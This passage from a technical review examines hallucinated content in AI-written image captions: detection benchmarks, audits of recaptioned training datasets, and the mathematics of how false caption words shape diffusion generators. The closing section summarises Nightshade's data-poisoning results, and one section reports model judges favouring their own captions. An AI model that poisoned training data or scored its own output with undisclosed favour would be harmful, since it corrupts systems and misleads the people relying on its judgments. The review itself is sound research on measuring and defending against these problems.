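
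| Captioner | Sentences per caption | False sentences | False sentences per caption | Detection by Gemini-3-Pro | Detection by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3 | 75.8 | 69.8 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 5.0 | 7.6% | 0.4 | 54.2 | 60.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 (32B) | 5.2 | 7.8% | 0.4 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 6.4 | 8.2% | 0.5 | 80.7 | 72.3 |
| CogVLM | 3.7 | 8.5% | 0.3 | 87.4 | 85.5 |
| Gemma-3 | 4.7 | 9.9% | 0.5 | – | – |
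| Qwen-2 (7B) | 7.9 | 11.2% | 0.9 | 86.2 | 85.3 |
| Llama-4 | 7.4 | 14.8% | 1.1 | 83.0 | 78.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 6.9 | 19.1% | 1.3 | 86.2 | 86.0 |
| Share-Captioner | 8.8 | 26.6% | 2.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 |

GPT-4o and CogVLM have nearly the same share of false sentences, but GPT-4o writes more, so its captions contain more errors. The small differences at the top of the table may not be meaningful. When the researchers rechecked 539 labelled sentences, 3% of the labels were wrong, which is large compared with an error rate of 6.5%.

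For many of the captioners, the most common error was describing attributes such as colour and texture incorrectly. Most captioners made more mistakes with illustrations and images of text than with buildings and scenery.

Errors were rarest in the first sentence, most common in the second to fourth, and less common again after the sixth. This seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' finding that hallucinated objects are much more common after the first fifth of a caption. Much of the difference could come from counting false sentences in one case and absent objects in the other. Closing sentences are often general remarks about the scene, so few are false, but any objects they name may well be absent. Either pattern makes CLIP score a worse measure of hallucination, because CLIP is most sensitive to the opening of a caption, where errors are rarest.

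Gemini-3-Pro was the best detector, averaging 79.8 across eight captioners, followed by GPT-5 with 77.9. GPT-4o, the judge in both claim-based studies described above, averaged 65.9. TripletCLIP, a version of CLIP built to be more sensitive to how words combine, averaged 52.0, barely better than chance. The sentences tested averaged about 17 words, so CLIP's 77-token limit can't explain TripletCLIP's low score.

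Better captioners made errors that were harder to detect. Detectors were also weak at catching wrong counts and errors about which way something faces. They gave higher scores to sentences from the start of a caption, whether or not they were true, even though they saw each sentence alone. When detectors were told that a sentence contained an error and asked to mark it, only 24.2% of the passages marked by the best model overlapped enough with the human marking to count as a match.

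### Locating errors in long captions

DetailVerifyBench, from April 2026, makes this last task harder by using whole captions, which average more than 200 words. Gemini-3-Pro wrote the captions for 1,000 images, 200 each of natural scenes, charts, software screens, film frames and posters. Overall, 63% of the captions contained at least one error. The rate was 26% for natural scenes, 41% for charts, 68% for software screens, 88% for film frames and 90% for posters.

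In HalDec-Bench, only 7.6% of the same captioner's sentences were false. If those errors were independent, about a third of its five-sentence captions would contain at least one. Longer captions and harder images presumably explain the rest of the gap.

The models under test had to copy each caption and put tags around the false words. If $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of tokens that people marked as false and $\hat{\mathcal{H}}$ the set that the model marked, then

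$$P = \frac{|\hat{\mathcal{H}} \cap \mathcal{H}|}{|\hat{\mathcal{H}}|}, \qquad R = \frac{|\hat{\mathcal{H}} \cap \mathcal{H}|}{|\mathcal{H}|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Precision is the share of marked tokens that are false, recall is the share of false tokens that the model marked, and $F_1$ combines them. The best model, Qwen3.5-397B, reached an $F_1$ of 0.13, while Gemini-3.1-Pro reached 0.12 and GPT-5.4 reached 0.07. These were among the strongest models available in early 2026, though newer ones may do better. The tested models were best at finding misread text and poor at finding wrong spatial relations, the most common kind of error in the set.

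Because human correction is expensive, Wang and colleagues also built a second test by adding errors to the corrected captions. One language model, Gemini-3-Flash, picks out words that a captioner could plausibly get wrong and replaces some of them. A second, GPT-5.2, tries to find the changes from the altered caption alone, without the image. The procedure removes the errors GPT-5.2 finds, gives Gemini-3-Flash the clues that revealed them, and runs again. After two rounds, finding the remaining errors should require looking at the image. When GPT-5.2 was given the image, its $F_1$ fell from 0.63 on the unfiltered errors to 0.43 after two rounds, and a third round made no difference.

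The artificial errors were far easier to find than the real ones. Gemini-3.1-Pro scored 0.66 on the artificial errors and GPT-5.4 scored 0.45. A strong model made each real error while looking at the picture, so the picture is probably misleading or unclear at that point, whereas an artificial error can contradict something in plain view. The two tests ranked the models in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.86, so artificial errors are useful for choosing a detector, but scores on them greatly overstate how many real errors it will catch.

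### Judges that share the captioner's blind spots

If a captioner mistakes a dark rectangle for a phone, the same model is likely to repeat the mistake when it acts as the judge. In the earlier formula, $s$ is therefore lower for the errors that the captioner makes, and the measured error rate is too low.

HalDec-Bench supports this. Gemini-3-Pro scored only 54.2 on its own captions, although those captions were hard for other detectors too, and none scored above 62.2. The evidence is clearer for Llama-4, whose 109-billion-parameter version scored 23 points below Gemini-3-Pro on Llama-4's captions but only 4 to 13 points below on those of six other captioners. GPT-4o gave higher scores to its own false sentences than to Llama-4's.

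In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 4,500 images. Each model wrote a one-sentence caption for every image and scored the captions of all 12. Every model favoured its own captions, even after the researchers adjusted for how generously each judge scored and how good each model's captions were. LLaVA-1.5 also favoured other models in the LLaVA family. A preference for familiar phrasing could explain this bias without any shared misreading of the images, so the study doesn't show that the judges miss the same hallucinations.

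The problem can arise even when the captioner and judge are different models. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o both to draft their captioner's training text and to count its errors. The judge might also miss mistakes that the human reviewers overlooked in the drafts, so the measured error rates could be somewhat too low.

Asking the same judge again helps only a little. Averaging ten of Llama-4's scores per sentence raised its result on its own captions from 62.4 to 65.7, while a single score from Gemini-3-Pro gave 83.0. *From Seeing to Reporting* (Shi, Gan and Jiang, 2026) found a similar difference in tests of visual reporting that did not involve captions. A second run of GPT-6.1 caught 17% of the model's misses, while a cheaper model caught 61% of them but also flagged more items overall.

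Different models can still make the same mistake. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) identifies 11 test questions to which three separately trained models gave the same wrong answer with high confidence. The researchers searched for such cases, so the number doesn't show how common they are. Saito and colleagues found one possible cause. When they paired sentences with random images, Llama-4 assigned a higher probability to hallucinated sentences than to correct ones. Because language models learn from similar text, they may assign high probabilities to the same false statements.

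Ehsan, Penttilä and colleagues (2026), in *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions*, had several fine-tuned models mark false passages in model-written answers and descriptions, then took a majority vote on each character. Their system came first in three of the competition's four languages. The models tended to disagree where human annotators also disagreed, so a split vote may mean that the claim is unclear rather than that a model made a mistake.

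## How often recaptioned datasets describe absent content

Few audits give error rates for the captions that developers train on. The largest dataset they cover is Recap-DataComp-1B. Li, Tu and colleagues made it by running a single captioner over about 1.3 billion web images (*What If We Recaption Billions of Web Images with LLaMA-3?*, 2024). In 2025, Zhang and colleagues at Tencent audited it, their own Hunyuan-Recap100M, and CapsFusion, in which a language model refines short captions. Yu and colleagues, at ByteDance and Carnegie Mellon University, checked captions from two models and the web text they replaced. Oh and colleagues, at Seoul National University, audited seven public caption sets and their own. The developers of MGRS-200k, a small dataset of aerial and satellite images, checked some of its captions by hand in *FarSLIP* (2025).

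In the table, two figures in one cell come from two judges, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, in that order.

| Captions | Auditor | Captions checked | Unit | Judge | False or absent | Clean captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recap-DataComp-1B | Tencent | 1,000 | visual details | GPT-4o | 24.9% | 29.7% |
| CapsFusion | Tencent | 1,000 | visual details | GPT-4o | 14% | 72.3% |
| Hunyuan-Recap100M | Tencent | 1,000 | visual details | GPT-4o | 4.2% | 77.9% |
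| LLaVA-1.6 captions | ByteDance and CMU | 1,000 | named objects | GPT-4o, three times | 17.0% | – |
| Share-Captioner captions | ByteDance and CMU | 1,000 | named objects | GPT-4o, three times | 19.7% | – |
| Original web text | ByteDance and CMU | 1,000 | named objects | GPT-4o, three times | 18.8% | – |
| Danbooru, by Florence-2 | Seoul | 4,969 | claims in first 64 words | Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 | 21.7%, 23.5% | – |
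| Recap-DataComp-1B | Seoul | 4,914 | claims in first 64 words | Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 | 17.7%, 21.9% | – |
| PixelProse | Seoul | 4,449 | claims in first 64 words | Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 | 12.9%, 16.1% | – |
| PD12M, by Florence-2 | Seoul | 4,989 | claims in first 64 words | Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 | 10.3%, 13.1% | – |
| LAION-pop, by Llama 3.2 | Seoul | 4,946 | claims in first 64 words | Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 | 7.7%, 11.3% | – |
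| CC12M, by LLaVA-NeXT | Seoul | 4,453 | claims in first 64 words | Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 | 6.9%, 9.7% | – |
| CC12M, by Qwen3-VL | Seoul | 4,490 | claims in first 64 words | Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 | 1.4%, 2.8% | – |
| Seoul's own captions, five image collections | Seoul | 4,467 to 4,991 each | claims in first 64 words | Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 | 3.0–5.8%, 6.0–9.4% | – |
| MGRS-200k, long captions | its developers | 200 | whole captions | people | – | 80% |
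| MGRS-200k, short captions | its developers | 200 | whole captions | people | – | 88% |

### Tencent's comparison with its rivals

Tencent's error rate for Recap-DataComp-1B is almost six times its rate for Hunyuan-Recap100M, but Tencent built Hunyuan-Recap100M and chose the method of measurement. Differences between the images do not explain the gap. When Zhang and colleagues ran their own captioner on the images from Recap-DataComp-1B, 5.6% of the details were false and 73.3% of the captions were clean. On CapsFusion's images, the figures were 5.4% and 73.9%, and the captions were more than three times as long as CapsFusion's.

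The method may still favour their captioner. During its training, an internal model scored captions by splitting them into details and checking each one against the image, much as GPT-4o later did in the audit. The captioner could have learned to avoid statements that such a check rejects without becoming equally accurate in other respects. The paper also reports the 77.9% clean-caption rate as the captioner's result on a held-out test set, so it may not come from a separate sample of the released captions.

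The Seoul audit supports the poor result for Recap-DataComp-1B. Its error rates are lower than Tencent's partly because Oh and colleagues' method split the text more finely, finding 10.4 claims per caption compared with Tencent's 6.95 details. Multiplying claims by error rates gives 1.8 or 2.3 false claims per caption in the Seoul audit, depending on the judge, and 1.7 in Tencent's. The 64-word limit makes little difference here, because only about a quarter of these captions are that long. None of the other audits in the table covers CapsFusion or Hunyuan-Recap100M.

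### Web text also names absent things

Of these audits, only Yu and colleagues' gives figures for the web text that recaptioning replaces. GPT-4o judged 18.8% of the objects named in that text to be absent from the images, a rate between those of the two captioners. This rate is based on only about 2,100 named objects, so sampling error alone is at least 1.7 percentage points either way, and the web text's place in the ranking is uncertain.

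The images came from Conceptual Captions and SBU Captions, which pair images with visually relevant descriptions rather than raw web text, so unfiltered alt text could well do worse.

Web text that mentions an object absent from the image is often accurate. In the MONET dataset of Aubin and colleagues, a photograph of a chess set is paired with web text in which an artist is said to have made the set from "found objects from his studio". A model that extracts "studio" and checks the photograph for one will probably mark it absent, though the sentence may be true. The text could still affect a generator in training much as an invented studio would, since the word is paired with an image that doesn't show one.

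Recaptioning roughly tripled the number of absent objects mentioned per text, but it also roughly tripled the number of visible objects mentioned, from about 1.7 to more than five.

The term "objects" is loose here because the extraction prompt that Yu and colleagues gave GPT-4o also covers textures and surroundings. One of its sample answers is "partly cloudy sky". An incorrect description of something present could therefore count as an absent object. Yu and colleagues also instructed GPT-4o to ignore conjecture, but one of their worked examples lists a container that "could be a ceramic" as "a ceramic container". If GPT-4o followed that example, it counted some hedged guesses as plain claims. That would probably raise the captioners' rates more than the web text's, because the web text's ten-word descriptions have little room for hedging.

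### Newer captioners make fewer errors

The Seoul audit includes a nearly controlled comparison of an old captioner and a new one. Oh and colleagues gave a version of Qwen3.5, a 2026 model, the same instruction that Li and colleagues had used for Recap-DataComp-1B. In one run they also used the same decoding method, always picking the most probable next token. On images from the same collection, the Qwen judge rejected 2.1% of the new captioner's claims and 17.7% of those in Recap-DataComp-1B. The Gemma judge rejected 4.9% and 21.9%, respectively.

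This makes the newer model look somewhat better than it is. The first 64 words cover most Recap-DataComp-1B captions in full, but Qwen3.5 wrote an average of 328 words per caption when given this instruction on another image collection, so the audit left most of its text unchecked.

Oh and colleagues used their prompt-ordered instruction for the captions they released. It produced more supported claims, but on the DataComp images it also raised the error rate from 2.6% to 3.6% by the Qwen judge and from 5.7% to 8.0% by the Gemma judge. Because the captions also made more claims, the number of false claims per caption nearly doubled under either judge.

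The Qwen judge belongs to the same model family as this captioner, and the error rates it assigns to the team's released captions are only about 40% to 60% of Gemma's. Blind spots shared by the judge and the captioner could explain the lower rates. But the gap between the judges in percentage points is about as large for most captions by other models, so Gemma may reject a few more true claims whichever model wrote the caption.

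The rate also varies with the type of image and the type of claim. Danbooru, a collection of anime illustrations, has the highest rate of the seven public sets, and Oh and colleagues' own captions also did worst there. Across the public sets, the Qwen judge rejected 30.5% of claims about text in the image and 25.1% of counts, but only 7.2% of claims that an object was present, so an audit limited to objects would miss many of the errors.

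Human checks are scarce. In the Seoul study, seven volunteers made 217 judgements of claims about CC12M images. They called a claim false nine times and were uncertain 46 times (about a fifth of cases). The model judges were uncertain about at most 3% of claims on the same image collection. The difference may be partly because the volunteers' sample drew about equally on all eight claim types, including difficult ones such as lighting. Even so, a dataset's error rate could depend more on how claims that people cannot settle are counted than on which of these two judges is used.

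The MGRS-200k check was stricter, because a single inaccurate or unnatural description failed the whole caption. The captioner also had an advantage, since it received a list of annotated objects with each image. Counting errors were still the most common hallucination. With 200 samples, the clean-caption rates have a margin of error of about five percentage points.

### False claims cluster in the same captions

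Tencent's figures suggest that false claims are spread unevenly across the captions in Recap-DataComp-1B. If every caption had the average 6.95 details and each detail independently had a 24.9% chance of being false, $(1-0.249)^{6.95}$, or about 14%, of captions would contain no false claims. Tencent observed 29.7%, more than twice as many.

Part of the gap arises because captions differ in length, and short ones raise the overall clean share more than long ones lower it. Tencent does not report how the number of details varied. If it followed a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, the expected clean share would be $e^{-0.249\times 6.95}$ (where $e \approx 2.718$), or about 18%, which is still well below the observed figure.

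| Dataset | Details per caption | False details | Clean, if all captions had average length | Clean, if length varied | Clean, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recap-DataComp-1B | 6.95 | 24.9% | 14% | 18% | 29.7% |
| CapsFusion | 2.58 | 14% | 68% | 70% | 72.3% |
| Hunyuan-Recap100M | 8.1 | 4.2% | 71% | 71% | 77.9% |

Errors cluster clearly in Recap-DataComp-1B and less so in Hunyuan-Recap100M. CapsFusion's gap is within the sampling error once caption length is allowed to vary, which is unsurprising because captions with two or three details leave little room for errors to cluster.

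The clustering probably has at least two causes. Some images are harder than others, so a captioner that misreads one part of a crowded poster will probably misread another. Claims also depend on one another. If a caption invents a red frisbee on the grass, a checker may count the frisbee, its colour and its position as three false details, though the captioner made one mistake.

CapsFusion and Hunyuan-Recap100M have nearly the same number of false details per caption, 0.36 and 0.34. Hunyuan's captions contain three times as many details as CapsFusion's, so a much smaller share of them is false. A developer who only wants to minimize false statements per training image would have little reason to prefer either dataset, but one who also wants detail would prefer Hunyuan.

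### How many false claims a billion captions would contain

At Tencent's rates, Recap-DataComp-1B would average $6.95 \times 0.249 = 1.73$ false details per caption. About 700 million of every billion captions would contain false details, with an average of 2.5 each.

The sampling error depends on how much the number of false details varies between captions, which Tencent does not report. A standard deviation of about 2 would be compatible with the average of 1.73 and a clean-caption rate near 30%. For a random sample of 1,000 captions, the 95% range would then be

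$$1.73 \pm 1.96 \times \frac{2}{\sqrt{1000}} = 1.73 \pm 0.12$$

This gives 1.61 to 1.85 billion false details per billion captions, or roughly 2.1 to 2.4 billion in the full dataset of 1.3 billion.

The judge's mistakes add more uncertainty than sampling does. GPT-4o rejected only 4.2% of the details in Hunyuan-Recap100M. As long as it rejects false details more often than true ones, it wrongly rejected at most 4.2% of the true details in that dataset. If the same limit applies to Recap-DataComp-1B, at least 21.6% of that dataset's details are false, an average of at least 1.5 per caption.

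There is no equally firm upper limit, because nobody knows how many false details GPT-4o missed. If it caught 70% of them and wrongly rejected 2% of the true ones, the real error rate would be 34% and the total about 2.3 billion. The Seoul figures, which come from a different method, imply 1.8 billion by one judge and 2.3 billion by the other. A fair estimate seems to be 1.5 to 2.5 billion, though dividing captions into claims differently could move it outside that range.

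Even lower error rates produce many errors in large datasets. Hunyuan-Recap100M would contain about 34 million false details in its 100 million captions. Oh and colleagues released captions for about 325 million DataComp images. Their audit implies that these captions contain 165 million false claims according to the Qwen judge, or 380 million according to the Gemma judge, counting only the first 64 words of each caption.

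### Datasets whose developers publish no rate

Li and colleagues published no hallucination rate for Recap-DataComp-1B. They asked GPT-4V to give 10,000 captions a single score from 1 to 5 for fluency and accuracy, and the average rose from 3.71 for the web text to 4.14 for the new captions. A fluent caption with one false detail could therefore still score well.

The paper also reports scores on LongCLIP, a version of CLIP for longer text, of 89.91 for the new captions and 10.09 for the originals, and describes this as a nearly ninefold improvement. The two scores add up to 100, as do the ordinary CLIP scores of 49.57 and 50.43, so they are probably the two captions' shares in a head-to-head comparison. If so, they show which caption matched the image better, but not how accurate either was.

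PixelProse's developers acknowledge in *From Pixels to Prose* (2024) that the commercial model they used hallucinates, but they give no rate in their discussion of limitations. They also write that the captions "consistently reflect the image content". In the Seoul audit, about one in seven claims in PixelProse's captions was false, the highest rate among the three public caption sets for CC12M images.

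Aubin and colleagues came closer to measuring errors in MONET. They showed annotators images from a pool of 5,000, each with two captions, and asked them to watch for hallucinations, especially in longer captions. Annotators could choose one caption, both, or "neither" if neither described the image accurately. The researchers discarded the "neither" votes and used the rest to rank the captioners.

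## What a generator learns from a word whose object is missing

What a generator learns from a false word in a caption depends mainly on the other images whose captions contain that word. Much of this follows from the training loss and basic probability, and a few experiments on trained generators test parts of it.

### What the loss rewards

Kondapaneni, Marks and colleagues (2023), in *Text-image Alignment for Diffusion-based Perception*, use the denoising loss introduced earlier to describe the open generator Stable Diffusion. With the noising step written out, it is

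$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,c),\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\tau(c))\rVert_2^2\,\right],\qquad z_t=\alpha_t\,\mathcal{E}(x)+\sigma_t\,\epsilon$$

As before, $\epsilon$ is the noise, $\tau(c)$ is the encoded caption, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction. The encoder $\mathcal{E}$ compresses the image $x$. As the noise level $t$ rises, $\alpha_t$ shrinks and $\sigma_t$ grows, so the noisy array $z_t$ retains less of the image. The double bars with the small 2s mean the sum of squared errors over the array, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages that sum over image-caption pairs, noise and noise levels.

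The best guess under squared error is always an average. If the same noisy array and caption came with a noise value of 1 in three cases and 0 in a fourth, a prediction of 0.75 would give the lowest average error. The best possible network therefore predicts

$$\epsilon^*(z,t,c)=\mathbb{E}\left[\epsilon \mid z_t=z,\;c\right]$$

which is the average noise over all training pairs with caption $c$ that could have produced the noisy array $z$. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, write an equivalent average for the direction in which the array should move at each step. A sampler that follows it exactly, from pure noise to a finished image, reproduces $p(x\mid c)$, the distribution of images that accompany $c$ in the dataset.

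When a caption mentions a lamp but the photograph shows a room without one, the generator still trains on the pair as an example of what "lamp" accompanies, and the loss does not indicate that the word is false.

Long captions almost never repeat, so $p(x\mid c)$, taken literally, would often cover only a single image. In practice, the network pools what it learns about a word across all the captions that contain it. The calculations below therefore use $p(x\mid w)$, the distribution of images whose captions contain the word $w$, and ignore the rest of the caption.

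### The mixture behind a word

Let $e$ be the share of images captioned with $w$ that lack its object. Separating the images that show the object from those that don't gives

$$p(x\mid w)=(1-e)\,p(x\mid w,\text{object})+e\,p(x\mid w,\text{no object})$$

This is the law of total probability, so it holds for any captioner. The value of $e$ is specific to one word, while a dataset's claim error rate averages over thousands of words and can hide large differences between them.

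If a quarter of the images captioned "lamp" have no lamp, an ideal generator would draw one in 75% of the images it makes for that word. It would not draw a faint lamp in all of them. The best noise prediction is also a mixture, but its proportions depend on the noisy array:

$$\epsilon^*(z,t,w)=r\,\epsilon^*_{\text{object}}+(1-r)\,\epsilon^*_{\text{no object}},\qquad r=P(\text{object}\mid z_t=z,\,w)$$

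Pure noise contains no trace of a picture, so $r=1-e$. As shapes emerge, $r$ moves towards 0 or 1, and the network completes whichever picture it has begun. False captions should therefore have the most effect in the early steps, when the generator determines what the scene will contain. Yu and colleagues cite earlier work by Na and colleagues that also treats an unreliable label as a linear combination of reliable ones.

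The images in the "no object" part depend on whether the captioner's errors are random or systematic. Among images that lack the object,

$$p(x\mid w,\text{no object})\;\propto\;e_w(x)\,p(x)$$

where $e_w(x)$ is, as before, the probability that the captioner mentions $w$ when the image shows $x$. If the errors are random, $e_w(x)$ is constant and cancels out. The falsely captioned images are then an ordinary sample of images without lamps, with nothing in particular for "lamp" to refer to. Systematic errors give some scenes more than their share, and the word becomes a clue to those scenes.

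In *Symbal*, Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues (2026) looked for such patterns in model-written captions. LLaVA-1.5-7B was 3.1 times as likely to mention a nonexistent handbag when the image showed a bus. In 10,000 captions from the ShareGPT4V dataset, false mentions of a white tablecloth were 17.2 times as likely when the image showed a table. Some of that increase is to be expected, since a captioner has little reason to mention a tablecloth when there is no table. The researchers expect models trained on these captions to learn the false links, but they did not test this by training a generator.

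### How cross-attention connects words to regions

In many generators, the caption influences the picture through cross-attention. Each position $i$ in the noisy array produces a vector called a query, $q_i$. Each caption token $j$ produces two vectors, a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. The network compares queries with keys to decide how much of each token's value to pass to each position:

$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})},\qquad o_i=\sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j$$

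where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, $a_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to token $j$, and $o_i$ is the information that the position receives from the caption.

A token's attention weights form a map of the image regions that draw on it. In *Text Embedding is Not All You Need*, Kim, Esmaeili and Qiu (2025) give the example of "a black car and a white clock", where the map for "car" should overlap with the map for "black" but not with the map for "clock". Many newer generators, including Stable Diffusion 3, process text and image together in shared attention layers. The argument about the loss applies to them too, but the attention experiments described here used older Stable Diffusion models.

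At each image position, the attention weights add up to 1 across the tokens. A single token's weights don't have to add up to any particular amount across the image, so every position can largely ignore a word. Training changes this only where the word helps predict the noise. A word whose object is missing can therefore end up linked to nothing, to the surrounding scene or to a similar-looking object.

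A word whose object is missing should link to nothing if the false mentions are random and the rest of the caption already accounts for what is visible. The word then doesn't help on those images, and its average influence weakens. A user who asks for a desk with a lamp would more often get a convincing desk without the lamp. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound*, a 2025 workshop paper on errors in generated images, calls a missing requested object "object neglect" and distinguishes it from the addition of objects that nobody requested.

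Generators also omit objects for reasons other than false captions. Kim and colleagues report that attention maps that wrongly overlap are often associated with missing objects. *Decoding Correlation-Induced Misalignment in the Stable Diffusion Workflow for Text-to-Image Generation* traces some omissions to biased text representations when words in the prompt are correlated. An object missing from a generated image is therefore only weak evidence that the training captions were false.

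When captions repeatedly name an absent object in one kind of scene, a generator can learn to associate the word with that scene. If captions of bus pictures keep mentioning handbags that aren't there, for example, the word "handbag" helps the network predict a bus. A prompt for a handbag might then produce a street with a bus, with or without the bag. People do carry handbags near buses, so some of this association would be accurate, and the generated image alone isn't enough to tell how much came from false captions.

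A generator is likely to link a word to a lookalike object when the captioner misidentifies something it can see. If the captioner calls a vase a bowl, the caption probably doesn't contain "vase", so "bowl" is the only word available for that shape. Prompting the generator for a bowl would later produce a vase in some images. If the captioner instead adds a fork to a correctly described plate of broccoli, the caption still has the right word for everything visible. Wrong names should therefore change a word's meaning more than invented objects do, if both are equally common. This is a deduction from the mechanism, and I don't know of any way to determine the size of the difference from the loss alone.

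### What attention does with a word that doesn't fit

Kondapaneni and colleagues tested how Stable Diffusion's attention responds to the names of absent objects, using a picture of a dog and a bird. The attention map for "bottle" was strong over the bird, and the maps for "cat" and "horse" were strong over the dog. In an earlier example, the map for "bottle" had highlighted a bird's neck. When the researchers pasted a real bottle, cat or horse into the picture, the map for that word was stronger over the new object.

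They concluded that the model looks for the nearest match to each word. The result fits the lookalike case well, but it comes from one picture and a generator that had already learned the words, so it doesn't show how a word's meaning would change after thousands of such mismatches. The meaning might plausibly change because each training step slightly strengthens the link between "bottle" and the region it was matched to.

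Words for absent objects can also alter the scene. The researchers added noise to a picture and had Stable Diffusion 1.5 redraw it with a prompt that listed 20 kinds of object, most of them absent. The more the model redrew, the more prominent an aeroplane and a train became. With the prompt "a bird and a dog", the content stayed much closer to the original.

Two further tests used networks built on Stable Diffusion that label each part of an image with the kind of object it shows. Adding the names of absent objects to the text made the networks more likely to confuse similar categories. For example, adding "dog" and "sheep" to the text for an image of a cow made a network more likely to label the cow's pixels as one of those animals.

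In the other test, the researchers trained the networks with lists of object names in which they controlled the errors. The score, which measures the overlap between predicted and true regions, was 63.3 when the lists were complete and correct, and 55.2 when they were complete but half the names were false. When the lists omitted half of the objects present, false names lowered the score only from 50.2 to 49.5. False words may therefore do more damage in otherwise good captions, though labelling an image is a different task from generating one.

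### What guidance amplifies

Users rarely see samples from the plain mixture, because most generators use classifier-free guidance to make images follow prompts more closely. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains the method for a generator that receives category labels, and it works the same way with captions. In some training steps, the program replaces the caption with an empty one, $\varnothing$, so the same network also learns to predict noise without a description. When it generates an image, it makes both predictions at every step and combines them:

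$$\hat{\epsilon}=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)+\gamma\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\tau(c))-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)\right]$$

Ordinary sampling uses a strength $\gamma$ of 1. Higher values exaggerate whatever difference the caption makes. The textbook's example uses 1.5, while Yu and colleagues used 7.5 in their experiments with Stable Diffusion 2.1.

*Cola2* (2026) uses Bayes' rule to derive the distribution that this combination points towards:

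$$\tilde{p}_\gamma(x\mid c)\;\propto\;p(x)\,p(c\mid x)^\gamma\;\propto\;p(x\mid c)^\gamma\,p(x)^{1-\gamma}$$

Guidance thus favours content that is more common with the caption than in images generally. It has no information about which captions are true.

Suppose a lamp appears in 75% of images captioned "lamp" and 5% of all images. The odds of a lamp are 3 to 1 with the word and 1 to 19 overall. If we treat all images with lamps as one type and all images without lamps as another, the guided odds are

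$$O_\gamma=\frac{O_{\text{word}}^{\,\gamma}}{O_{\text{all}}^{\,\gamma-1}}=\frac{3^3}{(1/19)^2}=9{,}747$$

at strength 3. The probability of a lamp is then 99.99%, even though a quarter of the captions were false. The table gives the same calculation for less accurate captions, with lamps still in 5% of all images.

| Share of "lamp" images with a lamp | Strength 1 | Strength 2 | Strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
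| 75% | 75% | 99.4% | 99.99% |
| 20% | 20% | 54% | 85% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Even if four in five mentions of a lamp were false, guidance at strength 3 would still produce a lamp in 85% of images. Guidance can't help once lamps are no more common in images whose captions mention them than in images whose captions don't.

The same formula amplifies a false link between a word and a scene, so guidance can correct random errors but make systematic ones worse. Suppose buses appear in 12% of images captioned "handbag" and 4% of all images. At guidance strength 3, a bus would appear in 59% of the images generated for "handbag".

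For a case that guidance can't correct, imagine ten similar bird species, all equally common. A captioner can't tell them apart and gives each bird one of the ten names at random. Any one name is then equally likely for the right species and for each lookalike, so the likelihood ratio between them is

$$\frac{P(\text{name}\mid\text{right species})}{P(\text{name}\mid\text{lookalike})}=1$$

and $1^3$ is still 1. Guidance steers the generator towards this group of birds, but the chance of the right species is 10% at any strength.

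Guidance can make a generator much more accurate even when the captions carry little information. If the captioner gave the right name 20% of the time and spread its mistakes evenly over the other nine, the likelihood ratio would be 2.25. Raising the guidance strength from 1 to 3 would then raise the chance of drawing the right bird from 20% to 56%. But guidance also amplifies a consistent mix-up. Suppose two similar species are equally common, and a captioner uses the first one's name for 20% of its own pictures and 30% of the second's. When asked for the first species, the generator would draw the second 60% of the time at strength 1 and 77% at strength 3.

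Real guided sampling only approximates these results. *Cola2* notes that the formula describes the direction of each step, not the distribution of finished images. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, showed that two common samplers, when used with guidance, do not produce the distribution in the formula. The calculation also assumes that the network has learned both distributions exactly. Pfrommer and colleagues point out that images generated without a caption are much poorer, so the network's implicit base rate for lamps may be far from 5%.

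The approximation can fail when guidance is strong. *Angle Domain Guidance* (2025) describes a theoretical result by Chidambaram and colleagues that strong guidance pushes samples towards the edge of the distribution, where even small errors in the network's predictions can push them outside it. *Theoretical Insights for Diffusion Guidance* (2024) and *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* (2026) both report that strong guidance also reduces variety. Pfrommer and colleagues trace part of this loss of variety to a pull towards the one image the network would produce from starting noise of all zeros. A generator given an uninformative species name might therefore draw the same lookalike repeatedly, instead of drawing each of the ten birds equally often.

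### Evidence from deliberately mismatched captions

The most direct tests of whether false pairs change a word's meaning come from data poisoning, which means deliberately adding bad examples to training data. In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) first tested plain mismatches, such as pictures of cats with captions about dogs. They trained a generator from scratch on a million image-text pairs and tested 121 objects and styles. The training data contained an average of 2,260 correct pairs related in meaning to each one. After the researchers added 500 mismatched pairs, people judged that 82% of the generated images failed to show what the prompt named. With 1,000 mismatched pairs, the figure was 98%.

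With 500 wrong pairs among 2,760, $e$ is about 18%, so the simple mixture predicts far fewer failures than were observed. Guidance doesn't obviously explain the gap, because if the right and wrong objects were equally common overall, ideal guidance at strength 3 would reduce the failures from 18% to about 1%.

Part of this may be because the count of correct pairs includes pairs with related words. For ten sample words in another dataset the researchers examined, these broader counts were 1.2 to 39 times the counts for the word alone. If only a tenth of the 2,260 correct pairs contained the exact word, $e$ would be 69%. The mismatched pairs were also more uniform than ordinary data, which Shan and colleagues think makes their influence on training more consistent. The researchers also count any image that doesn't show the requested thing as a failure, including incoherent ones, so 82% isn't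 the share of dog prompts that produced cats.

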